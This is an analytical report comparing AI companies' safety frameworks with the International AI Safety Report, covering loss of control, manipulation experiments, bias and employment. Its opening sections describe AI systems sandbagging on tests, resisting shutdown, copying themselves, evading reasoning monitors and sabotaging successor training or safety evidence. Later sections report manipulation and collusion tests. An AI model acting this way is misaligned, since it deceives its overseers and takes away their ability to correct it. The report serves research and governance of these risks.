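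Four other abilities that matter for loss of control are only research categories, for which OpenAI promises further study but sets no capability thresholds:

- working towards a harmful goal over a long period without human direction
- deliberately performing differently in tests than in real use, known as sandbagging
- surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining the safeguards placed on it

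The newer framework does have a category called loss of control. OpenAI defines it as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and divides it into three tiers. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily. A Tier 2 model does expert-level work on long tasks and can reliably evade a range of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the part on self-improvement.

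Anthropic approaches the problem through sabotage. Its threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have broad access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The company expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Such sabotage could happen while employees still believe they are in charge, which is earlier than the situation the report defines.

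Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also relevant because very fast progress would leave people less time to notice such problems. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

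In July 2026, Anthropic revised this threshold to specify that it does not count as met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. A company has to settle questions like this before it can act on a threshold, but the report can describe the risk without answering them.

### Which list came first

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023, before the Bletchley summit and eight months before the interim edition. OpenAI also published its first framework before that edition, in late 2023 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* already refers to "Tracked Risk Categories".

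The order is clearest for loss of control. Anthropic's change log shows that the second version of its framework, in October 2024, replaced a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. That threshold must therefore have been in the first version. OpenAI's early framework had a category called Model Autonomy, which the company later divided into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication.

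The change logs provide indirect evidence on weapons and cyberattacks. When OpenAI explained the 2025 changes to its tracked categories, it did not present biological and chemical weapons or cybersecurity as additions, so both were very probably in its first framework. Anthropic describes AI research as the new threshold of October 2024 and does not mention adding weapons then, which suggests that its policy already covered them. Anthropic had no early threshold for cyberattacks to compare with the report, and it has none now.

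These dates show that the companies did not simply take up weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control after the report identified them, but they do not show that the report copied the companies. Many of the same concerns were being discussed before either list existed. METR had proposed responsible scaling policies, and the governments at Bletchley had singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity. The report and the frameworks probably drew many of their shared concerns from these discussions.

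### What the companies changed after the report existed

The dates of the first frameworks don't show whether later versions moved towards the report. If the report strongly influenced the companies, their lists should have become more like it after May 2024, but the evidence for this is mixed.

In October 2024, five months after the interim report listed loss of control, Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint. Reaching a checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that the abilities it had originally specified did not call for those safeguards after all. It had therefore loosened its policy on a risk that the report included. Its new threshold for AI research did not match any heading in the report.

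OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, three months after the first full report gave manipulation of public opinion its own section. In the same update, OpenAI moved parts of Model Autonomy to its research categories. Anthropic has also dropped its cyber entry, although the report's 2026 edition contains more evidence of real attackers using AI than earlier editions.

Two changes in 2026 brought developers closer to the report, but both have better explanations than the report's influence. In one, OpenAI added categories for harmful manipulation and loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company wrote that document to comply with the law, as it states on the first page. For weapons and cyberattacks, the upper two tiers repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework almost word for word. If the report contributed to the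 two additions, it may have done so by influencing lawmakers, which a search for its name in OpenAI's documents would not reveal.

The other change was Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems, which does not appear in the 2025 summary. In May 2025, Anthropic had already written in its change log that AI systems engaging in "autonomous internal sabotage" were the main danger behind one of its AI research thresholds. By February 2026, the company was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Anthropic's own test results therefore seem enough to explain the new threshold.

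### What would count as evidence of adoption

The best evidence would be a company's statement that the report led it to add or redefine a category, similar to the acknowledgement OpenAI gives Meta. Testimony from the employees who drafted a framework would also serve. Even if a company didn't want to credit the report publicly, its internal records could show that a proposal to track a risk began with a chapter of the report.

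Distinctive shared wording would also help show that a developer drew on the report. The cyber thresholds in OpenAI's two frameworks, for example, are so alike that one clearly came from the other. There is no similar trace of the report. OpenAI defines loss of control in terms of directing, modifying and shutting down a model, and adds autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition does not include the report's phrase about having no clear path to regaining control.

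Timing is evidence of the report's influence only when a risk is new to the report and developers have no other obvious reason to add it to their frameworks. Human autonomy comes closest to meeting these conditions because it is the only new heading in the 2026 edition. If several developers set thresholds for users' dependence on chatbots in the following year, and neither a new law nor a public scandal explained the change, the report would be a plausible cause.

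Anthropic and OpenAI both published framework documents after February 2026 without a category for human autonomy. This is a weak test, since five months is a short time to design evaluations for an unfamiliar risk. The companies may also have good reasons to think that risks to human autonomy do not belong in a framework built around severe harm.

### How the companies influence the report

The evidence that developers influenced the report is much clearer. Bengio and colleagues cite the companies' frameworks throughout their account of how developers manage risk. Their example of an if-then commitment on CBRN weapons comes from Anthropic's 2025 policy. They also use Anthropic and Meta to illustrate threat modelling and refer to Google's framework when discussing safety cases.

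Some of the report's evidence about the risks also comes from the companies. The 2026 edition supports its concern about biological weapons partly by citing the precautionary safeguards that several developers added in 2025 after their own tests. Its evidence on the use of AI in real cyberattacks comes partly from AI companies' security analyses.

As a result, the report and the frameworks do not offer independent judgements on these two risks, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. When a company tests for a risk and publishes the result, the report can cite it, and the report's assessment then partly reflects the company's decision to run the test. The report also covers labour markets and human autonomy, so it does more than summarise what companies measure.

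Companies can also comment on the text before it is published. The 2026 edition names 18 industry reviewers, including eight of the twelve companies in the summary of frameworks: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. The other four, Amazon, Magic, NVIDIA and xAI, are not listed.

The list of reviewers shows that developers had access to the draft, but not that they changed it. The acknowledgements do not record what any reviewer asked for, and none of the writers gives an AI developer as an affiliation. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the draft. Anthropic and OpenAI both reviewed the 2026 edition before they published their frameworks that year, so it is unlikely that they failed to cite the report because they did not know about it.

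## Manipulation, tracked by some developers and not by others

Leading developers disagree more openly about manipulation than about any other risk in the International AI Safety Report. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

### Persuasive in experiments, less visible in use

Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion relies on honest arguments, so that people genuinely endorse their new beliefs. For example, a charity worker persuades a passer-by by telling her what a vaccine costs, but manipulates her by falsely claiming that the appeal closes tonight. The 2026 edition discusses both persuasion and manipulation because researchers disagree about where to draw the line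 between them, and experiments generally measure only how far people's opinions moved.

Experiments have found substantial effects. In a study of 1,242 people, conversations with an AI system shifted participants' beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with another person. In a study of 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda had nearly the same effect as real covert propaganda (21 points against 23). AI systems can also talk people out of false beliefs. Conversations with one reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months.

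There is much less evidence of such effects outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues cite attempts to use AI to change political opinions and to trick people out of money. However, AI companies that investigated influence operations on their services found little evidence that people widely shared the content, and only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This is possibly because distributing a message often costs more than writing it. People also have more to lose from a mistaken belief in real life than in an experiment, and they are exposed to opposing views.

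### AI systems against expert persuaders

When the 2026 edition came out, most comparisons were between AI and ordinary people, and the evidence that AI could match experts came from written texts rather than conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since tested AI systems against experts in live chats. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI system.

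In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

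| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that let them practise against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
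| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the second experiment, while the other leads come from pooled data. The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

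The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

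The study is strong evidence that AI systems can out-argue skilled strangers in text. It is weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because the participants had volunteered for paid surveys and the software put the human persuaders at some disadvantage. For example, they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A friend or family doctor might also be more persuasive than a debating champion.

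### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023. The others were cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Version 2, from April 2025, has three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is not among its research categories either, so the framework does not commit OpenAI to developing threat models or evaluations for it.

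OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit a framework reserved for severe harm. In its announcement of the new version, OpenAI wrote that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

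These measures may well prevent harm, but under the Preparedness Framework no test result on persuasion would now require OpenAI to delay a model.

Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue or cover it in its usage guidelines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility of its own. He had considered the persuasion category one of the best features of the first framework because other developers lacked it.

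OpenAI has since partly reversed its decision by listing harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators, though without setting thresholds for it. The EU Code requires signatories to assess this risk.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, in version 3.0 of its framework. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" by conversing with people. The threshold also requires a reasonable expectation of additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A chatbot that is highly persuasive only on low-stakes topics would therefore not qualify.

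Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. For a model that reaches it, Google recommends the same level of protection against theft as for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds. It argues against costlier security because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, explain how Google DeepMind measures the risk. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In each study, participants stated an opinion, then either chatted with the model or read one-sided information cards. Afterwards they stated their opinion again and could act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

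The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every chat, such as making the participant favour a risky fund. In half of the chats, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In the rest, they instead told it not to deceive people or invent facts. They then measured propensity, meaning how often the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and efficacy, meaning how often participants changed their beliefs or behaviour.

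On public policy, the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, whether or not the researchers had told it to manipulate. With that instruction, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% without it, but the instruction did not make the model significantly more effective. This fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that people respond to the volume of claims, and it suggests that much of the model's persuasive effect comes from ordinary argument.

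The results on other subjects were less consistent. The model persuaded more people than the cards did to change their minds about investments and to stake money on their choice. On health, it was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences, but only when told to manipulate. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already held.

Google has published one result based on these methods, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report concludes that the model was more effective than material made without generative AI but not significantly more manipulative than earlier models. The model reached neither the threshold nor the lower alert level that would have prompted a closer look.

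### Other developers' entries

The other two companies with entries on manipulation or persuasion in Bengio and colleagues' summary of twelve frameworks are NVIDIA and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. xAI has no such entry, but its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation under the company's own framework, alongside CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which is not one of the twelve, treats persuasion and manipulation as one of seven critical risk areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, has no threshold for manipulation.

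### Can a developer measure persuasion before release?

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show that a developer can measure before release how far a model shifts people's opinions, but it is harder to say what the result implies about severe harm.

One problem is that the efficacy score includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. The comparison with information cards is also a problem, because a fraudster without AI would talk to his victims himself. A human persuader, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, would be a better baseline for judging how much a model adds.

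Results from one setting may also not carry over to another. In the Google DeepMind studies, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showed significant differences. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm to test whether a model can, so they use small bonuses and invented supplements. In Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

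To settle the question, researchers would need to compare models' laboratory scores with their real-world effects. A threshold based on the scores would be reasonable if the highest-scoring models also made real scams or political campaigns more effective in several countries. If the scores were unrelated to real-world effects, a developer could not justify delaying a model because of its score.

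### Is the harm severe and sudden enough?

OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for very large-scale harm. It is easier to see how a pathogen could cause such harm in a single event than how a chatbot could. A persuasion campaign has to reach many people, and journalists, rival campaigners and election officials can respond while it is under way. Google accepts much of this reasoning, as its remarks on slower harm and social defences show, but it still tracks manipulation.

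Slow harm can still be severe. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give more influence to rich organisations, or to the AI companies themselves, which can decide what positions their models argue for. An election campaign that can reach voters in the final week also doesn't need its effect on their views to last ten months.

However, a shift of 13 points on an attitude scale does not mean that 13% of voters would change sides. The shift also took a median of 14 minutes of a paid volunteer's attention, and few campaigns could get that much from the people they most want to reach.

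The most useful evidence would come from field experiments in which campaigners offered AI conversations to randomly chosen voters and researchers later measured how those voters behaved. Researchers also need to find out whether repeated conversations make the effect last. If the effects remained small and brief even then, OpenAI's decision not to track manipulation would look sound. A documented case of an AI-run campaign that changed a national decision would count strongly against it.

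### Can a developer's safeguards reduce it?

Safeguards can stop a model from helping with the most obviously harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse when asked. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request, without any tricks to get round its safeguards.

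Google therefore had a threshold for manipulation, but in this test its safeguards against manipulation were weaker than those of two companies with no such threshold. This doesn't contradict Google's framework, because Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. It does show that whether a developer tracks a risk is a poor guide to what its model will do for a would-be recruiter. One company's refusals also offer limited protection, since somebody whose request Claude refused could have used Gemini instead.

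Political argument is harder to control because the same answer can inform one person and serve another's campaign. The AI systems that beat the debaters were told to persuade by providing information, which people also want from a chatbot. Restricting models to shorter, slower replies would make them less persuasive but also less useful, and the restricted systems were still about as persuasive as coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so making models more accurate would probably not make them less persuasive, though it would be worthwhile for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues add that labelling text as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation.

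Developers could test safeguards directly by giving a model the same persuasive goal with and without them, then measuring how many people changed their minds and how much useful information they lost. Developers could also report whether the influence operations they ban continue using another company's model.

On present evidence, OpenAI has a better case against a threshold that could delay a release than against regular testing. Researchers can measure persuasion in conversation, and the results have changed quickly enough to be worth following, but they have not yet shown what score would justify holding a model back.

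### Whether the report influenced these choices

Neither OpenAI nor Google credits the International AI Safety Report for its decision on whether to track manipulation. The two companies also made opposite decisions in the eight months after the January 2025 edition appeared.

In a note on the wider discussion that informed its framework, Google links to a UK government paper on safety processes, to METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but not to the report. In its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind also credits its collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government, which is too general to show whether the report's writers contributed.

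A better-documented origin lies within Google, which writes that it based its analysis of manipulation risks on a paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, published in April 2024, a month before the interim report. Akbulut and colleagues describe that paper as their own earlier work.

Akbulut and colleagues cite "Bengio et al., 2026", almost certainly the report's latest edition, as one of several signs of growing public interest in the risk. But their paper appeared in March 2026, six months after Google DeepMind introduced the threshold.

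## Frameworks with broader lists: NVIDIA, Cohere and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Three frameworks list risks that OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's omit. NVIDIA includes discrimination, Cohere includes insecure code and biased hiring, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has separate groups for accidents and for systemic risks in roughly the report's sense. But the frameworks set no thresholds for most of these extra risks, so most are not tracked categories.

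### NVIDIA's two scores

NVIDIA is best known for its chips, but it also publishes AI models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's framework, which lists four hazards that a frontier model might present: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and "at-scale discrimination". Discrimination is probably on the list because NVIDIA derives its risks from principles based on human rights and law, under which unlawful bias is an obvious concern. The list may have had little practical effect so far, since NVIDIA said in the same document that it was not developing any frontier models.

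NVIDIA first scores a product from 1 to 5 on where customers will use it, what it can do and how independently it acts. The highest of these scores becomes the product's overall risk level. For example, detecting objects in camera images is a level 1 capability. If a shop uses such a model to monitor stock and an employee reads the results, the product is at level 1. If a hospital uses the same model to detect surgical instruments, the product is at level 3, because healthcare is a level 3 use. If the shop lets the system act without anyone's approval, the product rises to level 5.

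The level determines who has to examine the product. At levels 1 and 2, engineers only document their test results. At level 4, a business unit leader has to approve a detailed assessment, and at level 5, an independent committee has to approve it. A frontier model starts at level 5 because its capabilities are varied and undefined, though NVIDIA can lower it to level 4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and technically restricting it to those conditions.

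The detailed assessment then gives each hazard its own score, from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4. Each other factor is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for harm that is permanent, instantaneous, hidden or random.

Simkin and colleagues give the example of a model that could spread disinformation, whose score falls from 49 to 5 with three safeguards. Their scale cannot produce 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. They do not give the values of the individual factors, but those in the table below would produce 48 and 5.

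| Factor | Before | After | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4 (high) | 1 (very low) | Blocking toxic prompts |
| Duration | 1 (intermittent) | 1 (intermittent) | – |
| Speed of onset | 2 (instantaneous) | 1 (rapid) | Limiting the rate of requests |
| Detectability | 2 (hidden) | 0.5 (easy to detect) | Invisible watermark |
| Predictability | 2 (random) | 2 (random) | – |
| Score | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 | 1 × 2 × 2.5 = 5 | |

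Other values would also fit, but these three safeguards can reduce the score from 48 to 5 only if frequency falls from high to very low. The low final score therefore depends on a very effective prompt filter, and the example includes no evidence that the filter works. The example is only a template, so it is weak evidence of how carefully NVIDIA assesses real products.

The formula has a more serious weakness when applied to discrimination, because it leaves out how many people a hazard harms and how badly. Suppose a model ranks job applicants and regularly marks down those from one ethnic group. The harm builds up gradually, so it gets the lowest value for speed of onset. The score is the same whether the model rejects 50 people or 5 million.

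Simkin and colleagues name two public tests for biased language, BBQ and BOLD, but set no minimum score for either. NVIDIA lets engineering teams choose their own safeguards because it considers prescribing particular ones for so many kinds of model infeasible. Discrimination is therefore not a tracked category. But NVIDIA sets no capability thresholds for cyber offence or weapons either, so it treats the hazards equally partly because it makes few specific commitments about any of them.

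### Cohere's ratings in the customer's context

Most frameworks start from a short list of dangerous capabilities. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares them with international risk management standards, lists "predefined frontier risks" and capability thresholds among the frameworks' main mechanisms. Cohere (2025), which sells language models to other businesses, starts from how its customers use them. It argues that a model's risks depend on who uses it and what data it can access, and its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* rates four potential harms on that basis.

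| Potential harm | Example of use | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising CVs for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual exploitation | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

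Cohere's list includes discrimination and insecure code because they can arise in ordinary use. Cohere rates the two malicious uses as unlikely because employers usually control what their staff do with company software. It acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

Developers also have a commercial reason to care about ordinary failures. A customer may have a legal duty not to discriminate, so using a biased hiring tool could break the law. Cohere treats excessive caution as a possible form of discrimination too, for example if a model refuses to summarise CVs more often when they are not in English.

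Cohere's method of rating risks in context is weaker for private deployments, where customers run the models on their own systems and Cohere cannot see their data. Cohere relies on these customers to monitor use, so it has little direct way to check whether malicious use is as rare as it assumes.

Cohere rejects thresholds for catastrophic risks and concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It considers the research on catastrophic capabilities immature. In its view, studies of biological risk do not cover all the steps between getting information and causing harm, and do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. The first criticism is reasonable, because someone with a good plan for a weapon still has much to do before they have one. The second was too sweeping even when Cohere made it, because the January 2025 edition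 of the International AI Safety Report had already described experiments that made this comparison.

Cohere requires a new model's tests to show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions before release. The company evaluates new versions for bias, using BOLD among other tests, and promises to correct any decline before release. Of the three frameworks, Cohere's comes closest to tracking discrimination and insecure code, because a bad result on either could delay a model.

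However, the rule limits how much worse a model may get and sets no acceptable level of harm. If the current model gives biased summaries of one CV in twenty, its successor is allowed to do the same. Cohere also doesn't define "significant", so several small declines could each pass and add up to a large one. The rule is weaker than a usual threshold, which would require action at a given level of harm regardless of how the previous model performed.

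An independent assessment suggests that a developer can list a broad range of risks and still have weak risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Cohere's was the lowest at 8%. Cohere probably lost points for lacking the kind of thresholds it rejects on principle, so its score partly reflects a disagreement about whether to use them.

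### The Shanghai framework's four groups

The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework's web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Accidents are failures by operators or models in safety-critical infrastructure, where a single failure can set off many others. For example, a model might misjudge demand on a power grid and cause a blackout. The International AI Safety Report would put accidents and loss of control under malfunctions.

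The definitions suggest that the laboratory drew on the International AI Safety Report. The web page defines loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This matches almost word for word the definition in the report's January 2025 edition, which came out about six months before the laboratory's first tests under the framework. The definition of systemic risks also resembles the report's, because both refer to widespread deployment and exclude risks that come directly from a model's capabilities. The page doesn't credit a source for either definition, and the wording could have come through another document. Still, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have no comparable overlap in wording with the report.

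Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote a companion framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It cites the report's 2026 edition for the view that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, and for the report's account of how to identify risks. At least one developer has thus put its name to a framework that uses the report, though mainly for evidence and methods.

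The laboratory's technical report of July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describes tests in seven areas. These fall under misuse, loss of control and systemic risks, but not accidents, the fourth group in the laboratory's framework. For most areas, the researchers placed models in one of three zones. Green allows routine deployment, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. No model reached the red zone.

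The researchers class only one area, collusion, as systemic. They tested it by having several AI agents work together to defraud people in a simulated social system. Newer models did worse on safety in this test, but the researchers did not assign a zone, explaining that the relationship between a model's capability and its risk is not enough to assess collusion. Fraud by cooperating agents is an odd example of systemic risk, since the report covers scams under malicious use. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, covers five areas and no longer includes collusion.

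The thresholds have the same gap. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since produced a second version of the framework. According to Tse and colleagues, it sets red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They mention no red lines for accidents or systemic risks, so on this evidence the framework lists both groups of risks without tracking either.

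Even in the areas with zones, the safeguards are not promises like OpenAI's. The 18 models in the 2025 tests came from seven other developers, including Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. If the laboratory puts one of OpenAI's models in the yellow zone, OpenAI has no obligation to act.

Tse and colleagues describe two kinds of accident in more detail. A business that adapts a model with harmless data can unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. A flaw in a popular model, such as an embedded bias, can spread to the many products that other companies build on it, and the original developer cannot make those companies install a correction. They leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse, but they promise to add them if such evidence appears.

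### Where the larger developers deal with bias, errors and abusive images

The larger developers address many of these problems outside their safety frameworks, in documents such as usage policies, OpenAI's Model Spec and system cards.

These documents suit some risks better than others. If a man asks an image generator for a nude picture of a colleague, the developer can forbid this in its usage policy, train the model to refuse and close his account. But a manager who receives a biased summary of a CV has broken no rule, so the developer can't solve the problem by enforcing its usage policy. It has to find and correct the bias in the model. It might then report a bias score in a system card, but it would not have to act on the score unless it had decided beforehand what result would stop a release.

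ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, notes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that testing under frontier safety policies often looks for dangerous capabilities "rather than verifying safety or reliability". A model could pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still tell a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

Bengio and colleagues noted a gap on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent, and the broader frameworks do little to fill it. Cohere lists sexual material about children, but neither Cohere nor the Shanghai laboratory has an entry for sexual images of adults.

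NVIDIA does not list abusive images or surveillance as separate hazards, but related capabilities raise a product's risk level. Image manipulation is at level 3, the same as discovering new molecules, and biometric identification is at level 4. NVIDIA says it removes known images of child sexual abuse from its training data, and its safeguards for the Cosmos models include a filter that blurs faces. The filter would presumably make it harder to produce a fake video of a recognisable person, a risk the framework does not name.

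Usage policies are weakest for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model, and that users can remove its safeguards and any labels that mark its output as AI-generated. Developers also cannot enforce their policies by closing accounts, since someone who makes abusive images on his own computer does not need one.

### Omissions in all three groups

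The seven large developers all omit four of the risks in the 2026 edition. Two of these, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy, are systemic. The other two are AI-generated content and crime, which is malicious use, and reliability, which is a malfunction. So developers can't be leaving risks out only because they arise from mass deployment.

Difficulty of measurement does not fully explain the omissions either, since NVIDIA and Cohere both name tests for bias that a developer can run on a single model before release, and a developer can check code for security flaws. The scale of harm from each incident is a more likely reason. One biased CV summary or fake nude picture does far less harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to address, even if millions of such cases might add up to a great deal.

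Many of these harms are also already happening, whereas developers wrote their frameworks largely for dangers that might appear later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged as a challenge specific to these frameworks. A company could reasonably cover everyday harms in a separate document and assign them to separate staff, provided someone on that staff has the power to delay a model.

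Developers seldom explain such choices in their frameworks. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated five large developers on whether they justified and documented their decisions to exclude risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 10%, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

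## Job losses and the developers' own measurements of them

The 2024 interim report and both full editions of the International AI Safety Report have a section on labour markets. Anthropic and OpenAI both measure how well AI models do people's work, and Anthropic also studies what its customers use them for. But no threshold in either company's safety framework depends on what happens to employment.

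### How AI could reduce employment

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. "Exposed" means that AI can technically perform or complement some of the tasks in a job, not that the job will disappear.

AI's effect on employment depends partly on demand. Most experiments in real workplaces find that AI raises productivity by 15–30%. Suppose a hypothetical firm has ten clerks who each answer 100 queries a week, and AI raises that to 125. If customers still send 1,000 queries, the firm needs only eight clerks. If faster answers attract more customers and queries rise to 1,500, it needs twelve.

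The effect on jobs and wages also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the expert part of a job, less skilled people can do the rest, so employment tends to rise and wages tend to fall. If AI does the easy part, the remaining work requires more skill, so wages tend to rise but employers need fewer people. The second case is worse for beginners, who often learn a job by doing its easier tasks.

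The February 2026 edition reported mixed evidence on AI's effect on jobs. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. But on one online platform, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

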